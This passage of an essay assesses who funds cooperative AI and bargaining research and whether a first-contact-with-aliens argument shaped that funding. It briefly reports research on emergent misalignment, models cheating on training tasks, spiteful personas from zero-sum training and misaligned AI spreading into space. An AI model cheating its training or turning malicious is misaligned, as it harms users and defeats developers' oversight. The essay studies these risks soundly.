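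Oesterheld's idea of evidential cooperation in large worlds extends this reasoning to distant civilizations. An AI could begin to reason this way soon after developers build it, so the influence of research on the AI wouldn't have to last until first contact. In the earlier calculation, a project's influence had a 36% chance of surviving 50 unstable years, but only about a 1 in 450 chance of lasting another 500 million years.

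The two reasons support only some of the same research. Acausal interaction is a reason to study spite, early commitments and how AI systems make decisions, but not simulated wars or the inspection of outposts, since the parties never share a border. A surrogate goal would help only if a distant agent could work out that it existed.

Many philosophers reject the decision theory behind the acausal argument, and nobody could ever observe whether acausal cooperation had worked. Teaching AI systems to reason about distant agents might also be dangerous, because an AI that never thinks about a distant threat can't give in to it. First contact adds relatively little to the case for this research for someone who accepts the acausal argument, but anyone who rejects it has to rely on the civilizations that ours could meet.

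### Other conclusions from similar premises

The economist Wim Naudé also expects that any advanced aliens we encounter will be AI systems, but his recommendations are quite different. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argues that such aliens may attack us to protect themselves or to gain resources. He concludes that humanity should speed up AI development, because AI might detect hostile civilizations and defend against them. He also recommends keeping the economy growing and putting more research into why we see no aliens. That research is compatible with the first-contact argument, since it would help to estimate how likely a meeting is.

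One of Naudé's arguments for expecting an attack uses a simple game. Aliens who hear a broadcast from Earth can reply, stay silent or strike. Striking gives them a positive payoff because it removes a possible future enemy, and the other options give them nothing, so they strike. But the game leaves out retaliation, gains from trade and the chance that a strike fails, so it can't show whether an agreement would be possible. Naudé presents the paper as a thought experiment and accepts that AI civilizations may prefer to collaborate or to avoid each other.

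Accelerating AI development would also do very little to protect us from aliens. If the average wait for a dangerous encounter is 200 million years, having AI ten years earlier reduces the chance of meeting aliens unprepared by about 1 in 20 million, even if AI would protect us perfectly. Acceleration does more harm than good if it raises the chance of losing control of AI by more than that. Cooperative AI research doesn't require anyone to take this risk.

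Riché reaches a different conclusion and proposes making misaligned AI less likely to colonize space. He estimates that other civilizations would recover 84% of the space we leave empty, and guesses that they would create about 90% as much value from it as a civilization from Earth would, so about 75% of the value of our expansion would exist without us. A misaligned AI from Earth that takes over space might therefore do harm by keeping out aliens who would use it better.

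Riché compares the value of a little more effort on keeping misaligned AI from spreading into space with the value of the same effort on alignment. If AI has a 50% chance of being aligned, the first is worth 56% as much as the second. If the chance is only 1%, it is worth 19% as much, because he assumes that aliens would be about as bad at alignment as we are.

Keeping a misaligned AI at home would prevent conflict at first contact more directly than teaching it to bargain, because it would meet no aliens. This would be hard, though, since developers would have to influence an AI whose goals they had failed to get right. One of Riché's ideas is to first train the AI toward the values developers would want it to have if alignment failed, then change those values if alignment succeeds. A suffering-focused donor may also see less benefit in keeping the AI at home. If it would cause no more suffering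 than the aliens who would replace it, keeping it at home would prevent only the suffering from conflict between them.

A third option is to work on the rules for expanding into space. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming territory there, but its drafters weren't planning for self-replicating probes that negotiate with aliens. Governments could agree not to launch such probes until they had settled what the probes may demand, promise or threaten. If first contact were 500 million years away, a century's delay would be one five-millionth of the wait. The rules could also help in the near term by preventing a scramble for space between countries on Earth.

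A probe's bargaining policy can be changed after launch. If a probe leaves at half the speed of light, a correction sent at light speed a century later reaches it after another century. If the probe travels at 99% of the speed of light, the correction takes 9,900 years to reach it, which is still short compared with the time until first contact. The harder problem is designing a probe that accepts genuine corrections but rejects forged ones, since a hostile civilization could send it instructions to surrender.

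## What suffering-focused organizations have funded

Suffering-focused donors have funded research on bargaining between AI systems since at least 2020. The first-contact argument is more likely to have changed their spending than other donors' spending, because their values give the most weight to threats between civilizations and some of the researchers they support have written about aliens.

### One donor behind much of the field

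The Cooperative AI Foundation got its first $15 million from a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. The nonprofit began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022. It pledged the $15 million in early May 2021, according to the *Polaris Ventures* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. That September it pledged $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University to help set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, run by Vincent Conitzer, who wrote the paper about Aliceland and Bobbesia with Oesterheld. The two pledges equaled about 9% of the roughly $200 million in assets the nonprofit had in July 2022.

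It has since become a much larger donor. According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry, last edited in April 2026, it granted around $30 million in 2025. Macroscopic wants to reduce existential risks from conflict, for instance through cooperative AI, to prevent malevolent or fanatical people from misusing AI catastrophically, and to improve the welfare of AI systems. Besides the Foundation, it has supported the Center on Long-Term Risk and a New York University program on mind, ethics and policy, and it invested in two early funding rounds of the AI company Anthropic. It is also one of three funders of Longview Philanthropy's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work*, which invites proposals on whether AI systems could be conscious.

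Macroscopic Ventures gives a larger figure in its Idealist profile, *Macroscopic Ventures*, which is written for job seekers. It says its team of 14 spends up to $100 million a year on grants and investments combined, and that it expects to spend much more in future. Neither total is broken down by cause, so cooperative AI's share is unclear.

Macroscopic describes its goal as a future "guided by reason and compassion", which many people who don't prioritize suffering would endorse. Including it here is still reasonable because of its ties to the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center disclosed in its 2022 accounts that it had received money from Polaris and advised Polaris on grants (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022). The Center's staff also advised on the founding of the Cooperative AI Foundation and helped run it at first. Clifton directed the Center until January 2025 and is now a grantmaking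 officer at Macroscopic and a trustee of the Foundation. Support for cooperative AI research from all three organizations is therefore not much stronger evidence in its favour than support from one of them.

### How the Foundation chooses

The Cooperative AI Foundation judges research by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. Research is important if it is likely to make advanced AI systems much better at cooperating for the benefit of all. It is neglected if nobody is likely to do it anyway, and tractable if its area is especially suited to progress.

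The Foundation considers future work when it judges whether a problem is neglected, whereas people usually consider only how little effort the problem receives now. A problem that nobody is working on today doesn't count as neglected if companies will have to solve it next year to sell their products. The Foundation also warns against funding research that several groups are racing to finish, since the result will probably arrive without its help.

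The Foundation gives priority to improvements over the next 10–20 years "or longer". It defines advanced AI as today's best systems and the powerful ones we can expect within the same 10–20 years. By Hanson and colleagues' estimate, first contact is at least ten million times further away than that. The words "or longer" do not exclude first contact, but nothing else in the Foundation's criteria would lead a grant officer to consider it.

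The Foundation also tries to ensure that helpful abilities improve faster than harmful ones. It prefers research on skills that raise welfare in many situations to research on skills equally useful for deception or coercion, and it cites commitment as an ability with both uses. This rule is a sensible precaution against research that backfires, but it may make the Foundation more cautious about commitment theory, which is among the research most relevant to first contact.

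The Cooperative AI Foundation had listed 12 research grants by December 2024, worth about $3.1 million at that year's exchange rates. The table sorts them by subject.

| Subject | Grants | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of games, decisions and commitment | 2 | $640,000 |
| Agents that learn by playing with each other | 4 | $540,000 |
| Tests and norms of cooperation, largely with language models | 3 | $1,090,000 |
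| Intentions, judgments and group preferences | 3 | $860,000 |

About a fifth of the money went to theory. Most of that was a $500,000 grant to Conitzer's lab for research on avoiding catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems, in addition to the lab's $3 million from Polaris. The other theory grant, $140,000 to Harvard, was for research on agents that commit to a strategy first to bring about cooperation among the others. None of the 12 grant descriptions mentions space or other civilizations.

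The listed grants total only about a fifth of the original $15 million, though the Foundation warns that the list may be missing recent grants, and it also spends money on staff and events. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* (2026) no longer offers tuition or a living stipend, so a student working on the theory of commitments would need another source of income. Each fellow gets $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing, and small equipment grants.

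The Foundation's preference for work on agents with different goals would suit first contact. It believes that the most important failures of cooperation happen between such agents, so it is much less likely to fund work on agents that share a goal. It plans to revise its research priorities in 2027, which would be a natural time for a donor to raise the first-contact argument.

### Lean years at the Center on Long-Term Risk

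The Center on Long-Term Risk has had much less money than Macroscopic. According to its *Transparency* page, volunteers started it in July 2013, and it spent $28,422 in 2014. It was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, until it became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. Its institutional funders include Macroscopic, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

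The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) ran short of money a year after becoming independent. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) blamed unspecified "recent events" and reported a 30% cut to the planned budget for 2023, partly through voluntary pay cuts. Its *CLR Fundraiser 2022* (2022) set a minimum goal of $750,000. After the cuts, CLR's *Budget* for 2023 still assumed £2.06 million in income, with £718,366 for salaries and £155,000 for grants to others. Its *Budget* for 2024 had a middle scenario with £2.3 million in income and a more ambitious one with £3 million.

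Clifton (2023) then asked donors for $770,000 toward the 2024 budget. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fundraiser 2023* (2023) lists four gifts: $200,000, $50,000, €350,000 and £30. Three anonymous donors gave almost all of this, over $600,000. An organization that depends on so few donors can lose much of its income if one of them gives less or stops giving.

The Center on Long-Term Risk asked for much less in 2025. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* sought $400,000 to expand in 2026 while keeping 12 months of reserves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises wealthy donors on grants, recommended $200,000 for the Center in 2025, from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2026 it recommended $207,000 and $155,000, from Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. These grants were all for general support, so one can't tell from them which part of the Center's work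 the donors liked.

The Center also changed its leaders and its research. After Clifton stepped down, Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor became research director, but Taylor left in August 2025. Niels Warncke now leads the research with language models, which concerns personas, the characters that models take on. The Center's researchers helped discover emergent misalignment, in which training a model on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it malicious in general. They also led work on inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it when not asked.

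The Center cares about personas because it thinks malicious ones could lead to astronomical suffering. With grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, it has also studied whether training a model on zero-sum games makes it spiteful in other settings. The Center describes this work as unpublished in its review for 2025.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's theoretical research is now mostly about SPIs, and it aims to use this work to influence AI companies directly. In 2025 it began drafting policies that would make powerful AI systems more likely to use SPIs, and it hoped to turn them into concrete requests in 2026. But the $400,000 was for computing and for hiring researchers on personas, one researcher to study when it is safe to intervene at all, and a community coordinator. None of the planned hires was for SPIs. By the summer of 2026, the Center had reported that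 "very limited capacity" was holding back its SPI research and had decided to hire for it. Six of its eight summer fellows were working on personas and one on SPIs.

### Small grants and where they led

The Center on Long-Term Risk also runs the *CLR Fund*, which is separate from its own budget and supports people and projects that could reduce s-risks, particularly from advanced AI. The fund can't pay for the Center's own work because that would be a conflict of interest. Three fund managers decide on grants by simple majority.

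The fund's largest grant since mid-2020 was $251,060 to the University of Michigan in October 2021 for Michael Wellman's research on designing and evaluating AI agents that bargain. The managers hoped the research would draw machine-learning researchers' attention to bargaining problems and produce tools that others could use. They disagreed about its merits but decided it was worth the risk. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation gave Wellman and a colleague $347,424 to measure how well competing AI agents cooperate.

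Most of the other grants went to individuals, often to cover the costs of studying. Several recipients later did research discussed in earlier sections.

| Recipient | Grants | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony DiGiovanni | $83,343, 2020–2021 | Leads the Center's SPI research |
| Samuel Martin | $78,165, 2021–2022, and £26,000, 2023 | Co-wrote the paper on when technical work on AI conflict makes a difference |
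| Caspar Oesterheld | $100,000, from 2021 | Co-wrote the 2026 paper on where SPIs apply |
| Nathaniel Sauerberg | $15,277, 2023 | Co-wrote the same 2026 paper with Oesterheld |
| Sylvester Kollin | £3,000, 2023, and £39,180, 2024 | First author of the paper on bracketing |
| Niels Warncke | £3,200, 2024 | Leads the Center's research on personas |

These six people received about $370,000 in total. Their work is an impressive return for a field this small, but the table leaves out recipients whose grants led to nothing visible. Some of the six might have done the same research without the money. Oesterheld, for example, was already a fourth-year doctoral student who had published good work.

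The fund has almost stopped making grants. The grants it first made in 2021 eventually totaled about $530,000. It made one grant in 2025, of $1,300, and lists two for 2026, of £1,200 and $5,000. One of these paid for research on acausal interactions between advanced AI agents.

The grant closest to the subject of space was $7,000 to Asher Soryl in November 2022 for research on the ethics of panspermia, the spread of life from one planet to others. The research relates to Tomasik's worry that settlers could spread wild animals and their suffering, but it has little to do with encounters between civilizations.

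The Center for Reducing Suffering works on an even smaller scale. At the end of 2023, it was trying to raise $100,000, or 1/150 of what the Cooperative AI Foundation started with (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2023). Its plans for 2024 included new books by Magnus Vinding and Teo Ajantaival and a video course on s-risks. It also spent time on outreach, such as at effective altruism conferences. The plans don't include research on bargaining, though these activities could persuade more people to care about suffering, some of whom might later fund such research.

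### Why nobody mentions aliens

None of these organizations gives first contact as a reason for its funding. Macroscopic speaks of existential risks from conflict, which could include war between civilizations, but its example is cooperative AI in general. The Center on Long-Term Risk aims to prevent the worst outcomes of developing and deploying advanced AI. In 2022, Clifton and two co-authors listed war between civilizations as an example of AI conflict, but none of the Center's easily found appeals to donors mentions it.

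An organization's silence about aliens is weak evidence about its motives, because it need not publish every reason for its work. If dangers on Earth already justify the work, a fundraiser doesn't have to mention aliens. The Cooperative AI Foundation also has trustees from Microsoft and Google DeepMind, and the trust it lost by talking about aliens could outweigh the donations it gained.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that first contact has a real influence on a funder's decisions, and that the funder would say so publicly 40% of the time if it does and 2% of the time if it doesn't. If the funder says nothing, the chance falls to about 13%. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would lead to a modest change as long as influenced funders often had good reasons to keep quiet.

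The Center on Long-Term Risk is different because it has written openly about strange ideas. Its 2022 appeal named evidential cooperation in large worlds as one of its three research programs, which meant asking donors to fund work on cooperating with agents we will never meet. Its review for 2025 described a manual for avoiding high-stakes mistakes in acausal trade. An organization willing to publish this would probably not leave out first contact from embarrassment. If the Center would mention such an influence 80% of the time, its silence should lower the 20% estimate to about 5%.

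The Center must know of the idea. Its managing director, Tristan Cook, has simulated expanding alien civilizations, and Maxime Riché, who has led one of its projects on personas, also writes about them. The Center nevertheless presents its research as a response to AI on Earth.

The spending is harder to interpret. The Center's work on malicious personas and SPIs resembles the projects that would become higher priorities if the first-contact argument were right. But the Center gives reasons concerned only with Earth that are enough to justify this work, and its interest in acausal interaction would justify much of it too. A donor could have funded the same projects for any of these reasons.

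A grant that makes sense only because of first contact would be much better evidence. It might fund a study of how to check a surrogate goal across light-years, or of what a space probe may promise on behalf of its makers. None of the 37 grants that the Center's fund has made since mid-2020, or the 12 that the Foundation had listed by the end of 2024, is for such a project. So the argument doesn't seem to have determined where any of this money went. That doesn't refute the argument, since perhaps nobody proposed such a project, and a funder who takes first contact seriously may think that research on AI systems here is the cheapest way to prepare for it.

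### Newcomers in 2026

Funding for cooperative AI research increased greatly in June 2026, when the Cooperative AI Foundation launched the *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* with three larger partners: Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Google's charitable arm also supports the fund. Grants last one or two years and are worth up to $300,000 in one tier and up to $1 million in another. The fund could pay for about 33 grants of $300,000 or 10 of $1 million.

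The partners expect companies to solve some of the problems of interacting agents and want to fund work on the rest, which applies the Foundation's test of neglectedness to a whole field. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the call covers realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure such as identity and reputation systems, and ways to monitor and control large populations of agents. Applications closed in August. The partners planned to announce the winners in autumn 2026 but apparently had not done so by early October.

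Commitment appears in the call only as one of the protocols that researchers should stress-test, along with identity and reputation. The call doesn't list incompatible demands, threats or SPIs as topics, though an ambitious applicant might fit them in. A proposal on contracts between software agents would probably fit, but one on what an AI should do when nobody can enforce a contract would fit badly.

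Another new fund, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, is only loosely related to cooperative AI. It covers game theory and economics, but its aim is alignment rather than cooperation between AI systems. The fund has more than £27 million, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that it backs about 60 projects and that its supporters include Schmidt Sciences and ARIA.

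Multi-agent safety is therefore much less neglected than it was. The Foundation's listed grants averaged about $0.8 million a year from 2021 to 2024, while the new call will provide $5–10 million a year, depending on whether the projects last one year or two. Companies also have commercial reasons to study how their agents deal with other companies' agents.

Bargaining and commitment theory has received no comparable boost. Its funding is hard to estimate because no one tracks it separately. If Conitzer's lab spread its $3.5 million over five years, it spent $0.7 million a year. If the Center on Long-Term Risk spent a quarter of a budget the size of its middle one for 2024 on SPIs, that would add about $0.7 million a year, though the lack of staff suggests this estimate is high. Under these assumptions, the total is about $1.4 million a year.

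A common simplifying assumption is that each doubling of a field's funding produces the same amount of progress. An extra $1 million would then be about 0.78 of a doubling for bargaining and commitment theory, compared with 0.18 for multi-agent safety, which receives $7.5 million a year. The money would therefore achieve more in bargaining and commitment theory unless a doubling there is worth less than about a quarter as much as a doubling in multi-agent safety.

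This is a crude rule, and it omits the university-funded economists and political scientists who have studied bargaining for decades. Their work makes general bargaining theory much less neglected than it appears from the figures. Far fewer people study what happens when the bargainers can rewrite their own goals or inspect each other's code. The answer to the Foundation's question of whether somebody will do the work anyway also depends on the deadline. Over hundreds of millions of years, somebody surely will, unless an early mistake prevents it. AI companies may make such a mistake within a few years, and on that timescale SPI research looks very neglected.

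The new funders will pay for many of the projects that are low priorities under the first-contact argument, such as identity and reputation systems, and leave most of the high priorities to suffering-focused donors. Those donors already have enough reason to favor commitment theory because it is neglected on Earth, so first contact matters only for donors who are still undecided after taking the new money into account.

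### What the money has produced

The grants have been much more effective at producing papers and tests than at changing how companies build AI. The Foundation spent $134,175 on a contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, in which AI agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. It drew 672 entries from 117 teams, for only $10,000 in prizes. That is a cheap way to interest machine-learning researchers, and some of the scenarios tested bargaining and commitment. But the agents met in small simulated worlds with fixed rules, so success there is weak evidence of how AI would perform in a negotiation where either side can alter itself beforehand.

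Other grants have also produced useful work. A project in Bonn studied when learning agents start to cooperate without anyone intending it, and it led to a paper accepted by the journal *PNAS*. Max Kleiman-Weiner's $293,574 grant supports research on how norms emerge among AI agents, using tests such as GovSim, a simulation in which models share a common resource. None of these results depends on a model of alien behaviour, and researchers can check them within a few years.

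A handful of researchers produced the main results of SPI theory within about five years, and they needed time more than equipment. Sauerberg's $15,277 grant, for instance, paid for time off from teaching.

Putting the theory into practice has gone more slowly. In February 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop on its proposed policies for AI companies. Outside participants said that the concepts needed more clarification and that researchers should first test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. The Center published a new agenda in April that put more weight on both. This is a good sign for the quality of its thinking, but it has delayed the concrete requests planned for 2026. No AI company appears to have adopted an SPI policy so far.

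To train more people, the Center ran a four-week online course on SPIs in August 2026. The course took 5–7 hours a week, and some participants did a paid project afterwards. The Center also uses the course to recruit. Probably fewer than ten people work mainly on SPIs, so finding even two good full-time researchers could increase that number substantially. The Center would then learn whether progress has been slow because the problem is hard or because too few people work on it.

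Research on personas has had more practical success. OpenAI and Anthropic both followed up on emergent misalignment, and Anthropic found that inoculation prompting can keep models from cheating on their training tasks and from becoming misaligned as a result. Companies adopt such findings without persuasion because they don't want their models to turn malicious. They would probably have done some of this work anyway, so it scores lower on the Foundation's test of neglectedness. Spite toward other AI systems may fall between the two, since it harms a company's customers less visibly than cheating or insults do.

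This money has also attracted other funders. When the partners announced the $10 million call, they listed Clifton's 2020 agenda and a 2023 paper by Conitzer and Oesterheld among the earlier work behind it. Suffering-focused donors had paid for the work of all three researchers when few others supported such work. The call includes little of what is distinctive in that research, such as its concern with threats. Still, a Swiss nonprofit's $15 million helped create a field that one of the largest AI developers and a government agency now fund, and the nonprofit did not ask either of them to consider alien civilizations.
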